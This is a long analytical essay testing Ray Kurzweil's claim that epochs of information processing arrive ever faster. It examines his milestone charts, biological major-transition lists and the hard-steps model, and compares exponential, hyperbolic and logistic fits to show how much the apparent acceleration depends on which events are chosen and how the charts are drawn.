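# Do the epochs of information processing arrive faster and faster?

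## The claim that each stage arrives sooner than the last

Accelerating change is the idea that turning points in the history of life and technology have come at ever shorter intervals. Billions of years passed between the first living things and the first animals with brains, but only about five thousand between the first writing and the first computers. Many authors have extended this trend into the future. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann said that technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1983 the astronomer Gerald Hawkins listed a series of "mindsteps", including writing, printing and the computer, with a shorter wait before each. The best-known version comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and a researcher at Google, who treats the history of the universe as a history of information processing and expects its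 next stage within a few years.

An epoch here is a period with a new way of storing, copying or processing information. A milestone is a dated event that a list-maker treats as the start of an epoch or as a similarly important turning point. A gap is the time between one milestone and the next.

### The six epochs

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) divides history into six epochs. Each uses the previous epoch's information-processing methods to create something new. For example, DNA built the organisms that grew brains, and humans used their brains and thumbs to build tools that now process information themselves.

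| Epoch | What holds the information | When it begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | A few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang, when atoms form |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Several billion years ago |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | With early animals that could recognise patterns |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software designs | With the first simple human mechanisms |
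| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology that has absorbed the methods of biology | Still to come |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | After the fifth |

Only four of the six epochs have begun, so there are three gaps to compare. By rough modern estimates, the universe began 13.8 billion years ago, life 4 billion, nervous systems 600 million and stone tools 3 million, which makes the gaps about 10 billion, 3.4 billion and 0.6 billion years. Each gap is shorter than the one before, but three gaps of random length would fall in that order one time in six, so the epochs alone are too few to support a law.

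The list of stages has also changed. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) listed the stages as cells, then DNA, then a tool-making species, with no separate stage for brains.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil introduced the law in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, to explain why key events come more often as time passes. In the 2001 essay, he argued that an evolutionary process, whether biological or technical, uses the methods from one stage to produce the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially, that is, by a constant percentage per unit of time. He added that as the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself starts to grow. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he illustrated this feedback with computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, while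 later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next generation.

Each method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then fast, and flattens as the method reaches its limits. A new paradigm then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, and the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. This makes the law hard to refute, because any technology that stalls can be said to have reached the end of its paradigm. Unless someone specifies how long the wait for a successor may last, no stall counts against the law.

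Kurzweil also held in the essay that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling about every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives roughly the same figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. The sum adds no evidence, since it follows from the assumed doubling, and nobody knows how to measure a "year of progress".

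In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil states the law more narrowly, as the tendency of information technologies such as computing to become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He reports that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is roughly thirteen and a half doublings, or one every sixteen months. Other people can check such a figure against the prices of actual machines, but it has no bearing on how long life took to produce brains.

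### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

The evidence for the longer history is a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity" in the 2005 book. It has about twenty labelled points, from the origin of life to the personal computer. Several, such as the first reptiles or human ancestors walking upright, are not new ways of handling information, so the chart's milestones are a different and looser set than the six epochs.

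The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic and run from ten billion years down to ten. Life is at the upper left, two billion years before the next milestone, and the personal computer is at the lower right, fourteen years before the World Wide Web.

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, rather than equal differences as on an ordinary axis. If four milestones occurred 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the last three fall within the final ten centimetres of an ordinary axis one metre long. On a logarithmic axis all four are evenly spaced, because each age is a tenth of the one before. The gaps between them, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, also shrink by a factor of ten each time. When age is plotted horizontally and the gap to the next milestone vertically,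 both on logarithmic axes, each point is one step to the right of the last and one step down, so the points form a straight line.

A line at this angle means that the wait after each milestone was a roughly fixed share of the milestone's age. Kurzweil reads the line on his own chart as continual acceleration, running from biological evolution into human technology. (Whether "exponential" is the right word for it is another matter: Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that an exponential curve would bend on such axes.)

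The way the chart is constructed partly explains the pattern. The next milestone on the list has already happened, so a gap can never be longer than the age of the milestone that opens it, and no point can lie above the diagonal, where the gap equals the age. A point falls far below the diagonal only if the wait is very short compared with the milestone's age. After a milestone one million years old, any wait between 100,000 and one million years puts the point within a factor of ten of the diagonal, on a chart that spans nine factors of ten. A list of events with no law behind it could therefore still produce something like a line, though it would take a calculation to show how good a line.

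Kurzweil expected critics to say that he had chosen events to fit the trend. He plotted fifteen lists together, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found that the trend line became thicker but kept its direction. He also used 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis had derived from thirteen lists. Combining lists is a fair answer to the suspicion that the trend reflects one man's taste, but a weaker answer to the suspicion that all the compilers share a preference, such as one for fine detail in the recent past.

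### The same facts on a calendar

The 2005 book also plots the data with a linear horizontal axis. Most of the milestones then cluster at the right-hand edge, and Kurzweil says this version shows the acceleration "more dramatically".

Sagan's cosmic calendar squeezes the history of the universe into one year, with the Big Bang at the start of 1 January and the present at midnight at the end of 31 December. If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, each day on the calendar stands for about 38 million years and each second for about 440 years. Life appears in mid-September. The Cambrian explosion, in which many of the main animal body plans arose, falls around 17 December. Agriculture arrives less than half a minute before midnight, writing about twelve seconds before, the printing press between one and two seconds before, and the personal computer just over a tenth of a second before.

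The dates are sound, and the calendar shows well how short human history is, but it is a poor way to find out whether the pace of events has changed. Whenever the calendar is drawn up, recent inventions will fall in the last fraction of a second. A scholar drawing it up in 1500 would have put the printing press, then about fifty years old, just where a reader in 2026 finds the personal computer.

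### Three claims in one

Writers on the subject often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that the gaps between stages have shrunk. This claim is only about the past, and checking it takes only a list of stages with reasonably good dates. The second is that the gaps have shrunk by a regular law, so that one formula describes the whole series. This can be false even if the first claim is true. For example, gaps of 100, 90, 20, 19 and 1 years shrink at every step but follow no simple rule. The third is that the law will continue to hold and predicts when the next stage will arrive.

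*Waking Up in Time*, a book on the evolution of consciousness, states that each new development took between a quarter and a tenth of the time of the previous one. It concedes that the choice of stages is "somewhat arbitrary" but maintains that the intervals get shorter whichever stages one picks. It then considers what follows if evolution keeps to the pattern. The range of ratios is compatible with shrinking intervals but too wide to give a usable date. If a gap of 1,000 years shrinks three times, the result is about sixteen years at a quarter each time and one year at a tenth.

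One can also accept the first two claims but reject the third. Korotayev finds that a very simple formula closely fits the Modis milestones, but he expects the pace of change to slow after the date at which the formula breaks down.

Kurzweil took the dates in his 2001 essay from the price of computation, so they depend less on the Countdown chart than its title suggests. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at 20 million billion calculations per second (100 billion neurons, with 1,000 connections each, at 200 calculations per second per connection) and predicted that $1,000 would buy that capacity around 2023. This forecast could be right even if the milestone series is an illusion, and its success would not show that the gaps between reptiles, mammals and primates obey a law.

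### How the pattern enters arguments about AI

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that humanity is in the Fourth Epoch and that the Fifth will begin when a computer passes the Turing test, in which a machine must converse by text so well that people cannot tell it from a human. Since 1999 he has predicted that this will happen in 2029. Yet the same chapter defines the Fifth Epoch as the direct merging of human thought with digital technology through brain–computer interfaces, and places the key step, connecting the upper layers of the brain to remote computers, in the 2030s. A chatbot that passes the test in 2029 would therefore meet only the first of these two criteria.

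The book also argues from the shape of the curve. Kurzweil writes that in the early 2020s the world entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". In 2005 he wrote that the trends were beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the point at which growth becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no knee, because it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the chart, so a chart redrawn after twenty years will show the bend twenty years later.

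Something similar happens when he tells readers that they are probably closer to the first superhuman AI than to his book of 2012. For someone reading in 2024, that means the AI arrives by 2036, and for someone reading in 2026, by 2040. The deadline moves two years later for every year that passes. The book also gives fixed dates, with the Turing test passed in 2029 and what Kurzweil calls the Singularity in about 2045, when people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence many millions of times. These predictions are proper forecasts to the extent that they can turn out to be wrong.

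Critics have treated the law as the foundation of the argument. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes it as a supposed exponential trend "proving that the Singularity is not just likely but inevitable", and explains the word "singularity" by reference to the point where a mathematical function goes to infinity. Kurzweil, however, calls the word a metaphor and writes that exponential growth does not imply infinite rates of change.

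### A credible trend or a rhetorical pattern

The claim could be a credible trend, meaning a regularity in the world that would be there whoever looked. Four tests bear on this:

1. The selection rule comes first. Someone states what counts as a milestone before looking at the dates, and a second person who applies the rule arrives at much the same list.
2. A measure that does not depend on the list, such as energy use, population or the capacity to store information, speeds up as well.
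3. The result beats a null model, which is a calculation of what the data would look like if the claimed effect were absent. For the Countdown chart, that means asking how straight a line one would get from milestones with no law behind them.
4. Forecasts come true, with dates and criteria that the forecaster fixed beforehand.

The falling price of computation does well on the second test, but Kurzweil's graph of it begins in 1939, and he extends the trend back only to the 1880s. The claim therefore needs separate evidence for the preceding four billion years.

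The alternative is that the pattern is rhetorical and would look the same whatever had happened. If nobody had invented the computer, someone making a list in 2026 could still have ended it with antibiotics, jet aircraft and space flight, and the points would still have run down to the lower right-hand corner. To the extent that this is so, the pattern reflects how people choose what to list.

A chart's dramatic look is not evidence against the pattern it shows. The claim may also be true for only part of history. The gaps may really have shrunk over the last ten thousand years, where the dates are good and independent measures exist, while the earlier part of the trend may owe more to how people choose events.

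## What counts as an epoch of information processing

Whether epochs of information processing arrive faster and faster depends on which events are included, so testing the claim requires a rule for what counts as an epoch. Writers on the subject use several rules, and even the first brains begin an epoch under only some of them.

### The criteria in use

Kurzweil counts paradigms, or methods of solving a problem. In his 2001 essay he applies the word both to the first cells, which introduced the paradigm of biology, and to five successive kinds of computing hardware, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 American census to integrated circuits. All five appeared within about seventy years. Anyone who divided earlier history as finely would also have to count jaws, wings, shelled eggs and thousands of other biological inventions.

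Kurzweil also uses the word for two different lengths of time. His Countdown chart shows the time between milestones. In a piece for Edge, however, he meant the time an invention takes to spread, writing that a thousand years ago a paradigm shift like the printing press took about a century to be adopted. Inventions could spread faster and faster while arriving at a steady rate.

Biologists have a stricter criterion in the idea of a major transition, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry developed in a 1995 book. In a summary the same year, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, wrote that neither theory nor evidence gives a general reason to expect living things to become more complex. Where complexity did increase, they suggested, the cause may have been a series of transitions that changed how life stores and transmits information. The book lists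 eight:

1. Replicating molecules came together in compartments.
2. Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA took over the storage of information from RNA, and proteins took over as enzymes.
4. Eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus, arose from simpler cells.
5. Sexual populations arose from asexual clones.
6. Single cells formed bodies with specialised cells.
7. Solitary animals formed colonies with sterile castes.
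8. Primate societies became human societies with language.

In most of these transitions, units that had reproduced on their own became parts of a larger whole. Free-living bacteria, for example, became the mitochondria that supply eukaryotic cells with energy. The theory therefore covers both the merging of individuals and the appearance of new kinds of inheritance, and an event can qualify under only one of them.

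Sex shows how hard it is to decide what counts as an epoch. Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, point out that sex changed how genetic information travels, because it cut the chance that a parent passes on a particular gene from nearly 100 per cent to 50 per cent and let separate lineages exchange genes. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, removed sex from the list of major transitions because a mating pair does not become a building block of anything larger and its offspring are not mating pairs. He treated sex as part of the origin of eukaryotic cells. He also merged chromosomes into the origin of cells and added plastids, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plant cells, which left seven transitions. Szathmáry acknowledges that anyone can define a list arbitrarily, but he thinks what matters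 is what the items have in common.

Jablonka and Lamb argue that, by the theory's own definition of a transition as a change in how information is stored, transmitted and processed, the nervous system should be one of the most important. Yet it was missing from the 1995 list and from their own earlier work. They had overlooked it because they were looking at information that passes between individuals, whereas nerve signals travel within one. They now call this "not a very good reason", since nerves gave animals a much faster and more specific kind of signalling than hormones and later made social learning possible. In 2015, Szathmáry listed the nervous system, along with the adaptive immune system of vertebrates, as an outstanding issue.

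By Jablonka and Lamb's definition of information, Kurzweil's series would also have to begin with life. They hold that something carries information only if a receiver can react to its form in a useful way, which limits information to living things and what they make. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book, begins earlier, with an epoch in which atoms hold the information but nothing yet exists that could react to it in that way.

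The engineer Richard Coren listed thirteen "critical transitions in evolution on Earth" in a 1998 book, *The Evolutionary Trajectory*. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reprints them and describes Coren's approach as based on information transfer. The list ends with writing, printing and digital electronics, but six entries are groups of animals: mammals, apes, hominids, the genus *Homo*, archaic *Homo sapiens* and modern humans. Each group belongs to the one before it, so it must be younger, and whoever compiles the list chooses which levels of classification to include. The twelve gaps between Coren's transitions keep shrinking, by factors of about three to eight. Adding the vertebrates, which another list in Modis's paper dates to 480 million years ago, would break this pattern, because they come 270 million years after Coren's eukaryotes and 305 million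 years before his mammals.

### Asteroids, orangutans and the fall of Rome

The canonical milestones include several events that have little to do with information. One of them combines the first primates with the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs. The impact made room for mammals, but it brought no new way to store or handle information. The version that Korotayev reproduces also dates this milestone to 54.6 million years ago, which is more than eleven million years too late for the impact.

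Modis's own list dates the first orangutan to 17 million years ago. Orangutans branched off from the line leading to humans, so their appearance belongs to human genealogy but not to the history of information. His sources also disagree about the date. One puts the branching at 16 million years ago, while another puts orangutans at 1.8 million.

Modis lists the wheel, writing and the first large civilisations as one milestone, 5,000 years ago. For him a milestone is a date, and its importance is the sum of everything that happened then. The wheel is a paradigm in Kurzweil's sense, and he names it among the first technological steps, but unlike writing, it does not store or process information. Writing is still absent from the major transitions, which end with language because Szathmáry regards what followed as cultural rather than biological evolution. The source lists also disagree about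 when writing began. Two give 5,000 years ago, a third gives 6,300, and the astronomer Jean Heidmann's gives 40,000, which fits cave art rather than any known script.

One canonical milestone combines the fall of Rome, the invention of zero and the Muslim conquests. The fall of Rome also appears on the independent list of the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, as part of the beginning of the Middle Ages. Literacy declined in much of western Europe afterwards, so the fall was a setback for information processing. Decimal numerals with a zero are a better candidate for an epoch because they made written calculation much easier, although people still calculated with marks on a surface.

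### When the major transitions happened

Szathmáry's revised list leaves out most of these problem cases, but it has no dates. The dates below are rough modern estimates from fossils and from molecular clocks, which infer the age of a common ancestor from the genetic differences between its descendants.

| Transition | Approximate date (years ago) |
|---|---|
| First cells with genes | More than 3.5 billion, perhaps more than 4.2 billion |
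| Genetic code and protein-making | More than 3.5 billion, perhaps more than 4.2 billion |
| Eukaryotic cells | 1.6–2.2 billion |
| Plastids | 1.1–1.9 billion |
| Complex multicellular life | About 1 billion for algae, 600–800 million for animals |
| Colonies with sterile castes | About 150 million |
| Societies with language | 50,000 to more than 1 million |

The gaps between these dates do not always shrink, because the second gap is longer than the first whichever dates within the ranges are used. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, and cells with a genetic code existed by 3.5 billion years ago, so the first two transitions were at most a billion years apart. The second and third were at least 1.3 billion years apart.

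Some of the transitions have no single date. Szathmáry counts more than twenty separate origins of multicellular life, and dating the milestone by the first animals instead of the first large algae moves it by several hundred million years. He also thinks nobody could tell during a transition whether it would prove to be major. If he is right, it is too early to know whether computers belong on a list with the genetic code.

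### Five media and four gaps

A rule closer to Kurzweil's claim is that an epoch begins when information is stored, copied or processed in a new medium, meaning a new kind of physical state that carries information. Five events remain after excluding new codes in an old medium, such as alphabets and decimal numerals, and new animals, tools and empires.

| New medium | Date used (years before 2026) | Plausible range | Gap before the next |
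|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleic acids, with the origin of life | 4 billion | 3.5–4.3 billion | 3.4 billion years |
| Signals between nerve cells | 600 million | 550–800 million | 600 million years |
| Language | 135,000 | 50,000 to more than 2 million | 130,000 years |
| Writing | 5,300 | 5,000–5,500 | 5,200 years |
| Electronic computers | 81 | 78–87 | None yet |

Fossils give a lower limit for the age of life. For the upper end, Moody, Álvarez-Carretero, Mahendrarajah and colleagues (2024) used molecular clocks in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor and its impact on the early Earth system*. They dated the last common ancestor of everything alive today to about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion, and life must be older than that ancestor.

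Language is harder to date than the other four because speech leaves no fossils. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago* (Miyagawa, DeSalle, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2025) argues from genetics that human populations began to separate about 135,000 years ago and that, because all their descendants have language, the capacity must be at least that old. Some archaeologists put full language closer to 50,000 years ago, when art and ornaments become common. In one of the lists that Modis used, the anthropologist Phillip Tobias inferred spoken language at 2.3 million years ago.

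Each of the four gaps is shorter than the one before it for any dates within these ranges, but the factors are very unequal. The second gap is about 6 times shorter than the first, the third about 4,600 times shorter than the second, and the fourth 25 times shorter than the third. If language is a million years old, the last two factors become about 600 and 190. The five media therefore support the claim that the gaps have shrunk, but they show no constant ratio that could be used to predict the date of a sixth.

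Four gaps in random order would run from longest to shortest in 1 case out of 24, or about 4 per cent. For the three gaps between Kurzweil's epochs, the chance is 1 in 6. Four shrinking gaps would be modest evidence of a real trend if someone had chosen the rule for what counts as an epoch without knowing the dates. But anyone who proposes such a rule today already knows that brains came long after cells, and computers long after writing.

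### Lumping and splitting

Whether the gaps keep shrinking also depends on how finely one divides the history. If one adds the alphabet (about 1850 BCE) and paper (105 CE, by Chinese tradition), the gaps after writing become about 1,450, 1,950 and 1,840 years, so the second gap is longer than the first. The alphabet causes this, since adding only paper would leave gaps of 3,400 and 1,840 years, which still shrink.

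Someone else might add printing with movable type, in about 1450, and the electric telegraph, in 1844. The gaps after writing then become about 4,750, 390 and 100 years, so each gap is still shorter than the one before. There are now six gaps instead of four, and random order would produce this pattern only once in 720 times. Two people who agree on every date can therefore disagree about whether there is strong evidence of acceleration or none.

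A strict reading of the rule excludes all four additions. The alphabet is a code, paper replaced other surfaces for the same marks, a printed page is still ink on paper, and the telegraph carries messages without keeping them. But each exclusion is debatable. A printing press is a new way to copy information, and many people would call paper a medium more readily than they would speech.

The early part of the series has the same problem. Kurzweil's 2001 essay treats cells and DNA as separate stages. The organisms of 3.5 billion years ago almost certainly had DNA, so it appeared within about a billion years of the first cells. Tool-makers, the next stage, came more than three billion years after DNA. The second gap is therefore longer than the first, which contradicts Kurzweil's claim of acceleration. The 2005 chapter puts self-replicating molecules and DNA in one epoch, which removes the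 exception.

The list of five media also merges RNA and DNA into one medium. Jablonka and Lamb instead suggest that the move from RNA to DNA and proteins was probably two transitions, one that made DNA the hereditary material and another that produced the genetic code.

The adaptive immune system, which Szathmáry grouped with the nervous system, is another awkward candidate. It appeared in early vertebrates roughly 500 million years ago, and it stores a record of past infections in populations of specialised cells. If it counts as a new medium, it came about 100 million years after nervous systems and about 500 million years before language, so again the intervals do not keep getting shorter.

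Modis lumped events together on a larger scale. He sorted 302 dates into time buckets that are wider for older dates, each chosen to hold one cluster of events. One canonical milestone, which Korotayev's version puts at 430 million years ago, includes both the Cambrian explosion and the first reptiles, although Modis's sources place them about 190 million years apart. In the twentieth century, he keeps modern physics and the transistor separate, although they are only fifty years apart. The wide buckets remove most of the short gaps that a finer list would have in the distant past.

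### The hard-steps model

One reason to use random order as the standard of comparison is that a well-known model of evolution predicts it. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the model in 1983 to explain why humans appeared so late. Evolution took about four billion years to produce them, a large part of the time the Sun will keep the Earth habitable. There is no obvious reason for biology and the life of a star to run on similar timescales. Carter suggested that intelligent life normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet has available, so it never appears on most planets and tends to appear late on the few where it does.

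In the model, intelligent life requires several hard steps in a fixed order, each so improbable that its average waiting time is much longer than the habitable period *T*. If a step has an average waiting time τ, the probability that it takes about *t* years is proportional to e<sup>−t/τ</sup>. When τ is much larger than *T*, this factor is close to 1 for every *t* up to *T*. On a planet where all the steps succeed in time, a step is therefore about as likely to take a long time as a short one, provided that the others still fit into the habitable period.

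If all *n* hard steps are completed within a habitable period of length *T*, they divide it into *n* waits and the time left after the last step. Each of these intervals has the same average length, *T*/(*n* + 1). For five steps and a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, the average is about 900 million years. The averages are equal even if one step is a thousand times less likely than another. A harder step makes it less likely that all the steps are completed, but when they are, that step takes no longer on average than the others.

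Although the gaps between hard steps have equal averages, their actual lengths in any one history vary widely, and every order is equally likely. If five events are all hard steps, the four gaps between them therefore have a 1 in 24 chance of getting shorter each time. The later events on the list of media are not hard steps, however. People invented writing independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, so it cannot have been extremely improbable once large settled societies existed. The model can apply only to the biological part of the series.

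Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare*, used the dates of transitions such as the origins of life and of eukaryotic cells to estimate how hard those transitions were. They began with very broad assumptions about waiting times and updated them with the dates. The expected waiting times were longer than the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. This result depends on treating the transitions as rare accidents. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of repeated origins, or another explanation for the long waits, could overturn it.

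Mills, Macalady, Frank and colleagues (2025) offer such an explanation in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, proposing that there may have been no hard steps. A transition can look unique because other lineages that made it died out, or because the first to succeed left no room for later ones. The long waits before biological milestones may have lasted until the environment allowed them. Large animals, for example, could not evolve until the air and oceans held enough oxygen.

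The two models disagree about whether intelligent life is rare, but neither needs Kurzweil's mechanism, in which each stage of evolution speeds up the next. The biological dates cannot show whether that mechanism operated, because life, nervous systems and language give only two gaps to compare. Given the ranges above, the first gap lasted 2.7 to 3.75 billion years and the second 550 to 800 million, so the first was roughly three to seven times as long. If all three events were hard steps, every division of the combined time between the two gaps would be equally likely. The first gap would then be at least that many times as long as the second in 13 to 23 per cent of cases, depending on the dates, which is too often to rule out chance.

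The result also depends on where the series begins. Kurzweil's first gap, which ends with the appearance of life, is his longest because he starts with the early universe. If the series starts with the formation of the Earth instead, the first gap is at most a billion years, and the next, from life to nervous systems, is at least 2.7 billion.

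## Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic acceleration

Kurzweil calls the acceleration of milestones exponential, Korotayev calls it hyperbolic, and Modis thinks it is the first half of a logistic curve. All three curves can fit much the same past, but they imply different futures. Exponential growth continues indefinitely at the same percentage rate, hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, and logistic growth levels off.

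### The three curves

In the formulas below, *y* is the growing quantity, *t* is the time in years, and d*y*/d*t* is the amount that *y* gains per year.

| Curve | Formula | d*y*/d*t* | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *y* = *y*₀e<sup>*rt*</sup> | *ry* | Constant |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *C*/(*t*∗ − *t*) | *y*²/*C* | Rises in proportion to *y* |
| Logistic | *y* = *M*/(1 + e<sup>−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)</sup>) | *ay*(1 − *y*/*M*) | Falls towards zero as *y* nears *M* |

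The hyperbolic formula divides by zero at *t*∗, the singularity date. In the logistic formula, *y* has a ceiling, *M*, and reaches half of it at the midpoint, *t*₀. The remaining letters are constants that set the size and speed of the growth.

The next table follows three quantities that start at 1 and at first grow by 1 per cent a year.

| Year | Exponential: e<sup>0.01*t*</sup> | Hyperbolic: 100/(100 − *t*) | Logistic with a ceiling of 10: 10/(1 + 9e<sup>−*t*/90</sup>) |
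|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.32 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.50 |
| 200 | 7.39 | No meaningful value | 5.06 |
| 500 | 148 | No meaningful value | 9.66 |

The hyperbolic quantity grows tenfold in the first 90 years and tenfold again in the next nine, then becomes infinite in year 100. The exponential and logistic quantities differ by only 2 per cent after 50 years, but by year 500 the exponential quantity is fifteen times the logistic one.

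### Steady growth does not bring stages sooner

Suppose that a new stage begins whenever *y* doubles. If *y* grows exponentially at 1 per cent a year, it doubles every 69 years, so the stages are evenly spaced. Modis (2012) noted in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the number of transistors on an Intel microprocessor had doubled every two years since the early 1970s, so by this definition a new stage had begun every two years.

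The gaps do shrink if a stage is a fixed amount of growth instead of a doubling. The exponential quantity in the table passes 2, 3, 4 and 5 after 69, 110, 139 and 161 years, at gaps of 69, 41, 29 and 22 years. But the gaps shrink by a smaller proportion each time, and the series has no final date. Kurzweil's evidence that computing gets exponentially cheaper therefore does not imply that epochs arrive sooner. He would also have to show how much computing an epoch requires, and that each epoch multiplies it by a smaller factor than the last.

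On the hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The quantity in the table doubles after 50 years, again after another 25 and again after another 12.5.

### Gaps that shrink by a constant factor

The same pattern appears when milestones close in on a date *t*∗ and each is a fixed fraction *q* of the previous one's distance from it. The rate of milestones follows in four steps:

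1. If a milestone is *D* years before *t*∗, the next is *qD* years before it. The gap between them is *D* − *qD*, or (1 − *q*)*D*.
2. The following gap is (1 − *q*)*qD*, which is *q* times as long. The gaps therefore form a geometric series: *g*, *qg*, *q*²*g* and so on.
3. Because *q* is less than 1, even infinitely many gaps have a finite sum, *g*/(1 − *q*). This sum equals *D*, so all the milestones fit in before *t*∗.
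4. The rate is one milestone per gap, or 1/[(1 − *q*)*D*]. Since *D* is *t*∗ − *t*, the rate is *C*/(*t*∗ − *t*), with *C* = 1/(1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.5 and a first gap of 1,000 years, *C* is 2 and the series ends 2,000 years after the first milestone.

| Milestone | Year | Years left until *t*∗ | Gap before the next | Milestones per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
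| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 500 | 250 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,750 | 250 | 125 | 8 |
| 5 | 1,875 | 125 | 62.5 | 16 |
| 6 | 1,937.5 | 62.5 | 31.25 | 32 |

The rate doubles with every milestone, so it grows exponentially with the milestone number. But each doubling takes half as long as the last (1,000, 500, then 250 years), so the rate grows hyperbolically over time.

Modis and Korotayev use different words for nearly the same data. Modis assumes that all milestones are equally important and defines the complexity each one adds as its importance divided by the time until the next milestone. Korotayev divides one by that time and calls the result the rate of macrodevelopment. Apart from a constant, these are the same quantity. Modis plots it against the milestone number, because recent milestones are too close together to fit an exponential or logistic function of time. Korotayev plots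 it against the years left until *t*∗.

Modis's exponential fit predicts future gaps of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, each about 0.47 times the one before. Infinitely many such gaps would total only about 25 years, so his exponential has a singularity date too. He recognised this, writing that an exponential law would mean an "imminent singularity". Korotayev's fitted *C* of about 2.05 corresponds to a *q* of 0.51, close to Modis's 0.47.

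(The value of *C* depends partly on convention. In the example it is 2 if one plots each rate at the start of its gap, but 1.5 if one plots it in the middle. The singularity date is the same either way.)

The hyperbolic law can also take the form d*y*/d*t* = *y*²/*C*, where *y* is now the rate of milestones. When the rate doubles, it increases four times as fast, compared with twice as fast under exponential growth. In the example, the rate grows by 0.05 per cent a year at the first milestone and by 0.8 per cent a year at the fifth.

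In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) derived this equation from the assumption that new things arise as combinations of existing ones. Each addition then multiplies the number of possible combinations by a roughly constant factor, so the rate grows exponentially with the number of milestones. This number grows slowly, rising by one each time the remaining time halves in the example above. They also found that the infinity disappears if the model advances in fixed time steps, because it arises only when the steps can become arbitrarily short. They conclude that the singularity date has practically nothing to do with any real limit or slowdown.

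The algebra also does not determine what happens at *t*∗. *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions* describes a study by Chaline and colleagues, who found that major events in the evolution of North American horses, primates and rodents followed a geometric series, with each gap about 1.7 times shorter than the last. For the horses, *t*∗ falls roughly at the present. They died out in North America about ten thousand years ago, so their series ended in extinction rather than a burst of new species. The paper cautions that the high statistical significance means little unless the events were dated independently of the mathematical analysis. Gaps can also lengthen by a constant factor, as a chapter in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) reports for echinoderms, the group that includes starfish.

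### The dispute over extending the chart

In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum criticised Kurzweil's Countdown chart in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*. Drum agreed that computers would probably match human intelligence, but the chart stopped about thirty years before Kurzweil's book came out. When Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart, and that the singularity should be imminent rather than forty years away.

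Drum's result follows from measuring time back from the present. If the gap after each milestone is a fixed share of that milestone's age, then *t*∗ is the present, and the next milestone should come within weeks of one that is a month old.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly took the argument further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that a log-log chart puts the singularity at the present whenever someone draws it, so Benjamin Franklin, had he lived to draw one in 1800, would have found it due that year. Ordinary charts have a similar problem, Kelly added, because the steep part of an exponential curve moves with the date of the chart, as Kurzweil's "knee" does.

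Kurzweil told Drum by e-mail that one cannot extend a line on a log-log chart because a logarithmic time axis cannot go into the future. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and wrote that the chart shows only that paradigm shifts accelerated in the past.

He is right about the axis, on which equal steps to the right lead from ten years ago to one year ago and then to five weeks ago, but never to the present. But Drum had stopped at the previous month, which is on the axis. If the gaps between milestones had stayed the same fraction of each milestone's age, many milestones should have occurred in the few years before 2005. Their absence is fair evidence against a law that puts *t*∗ at the present.

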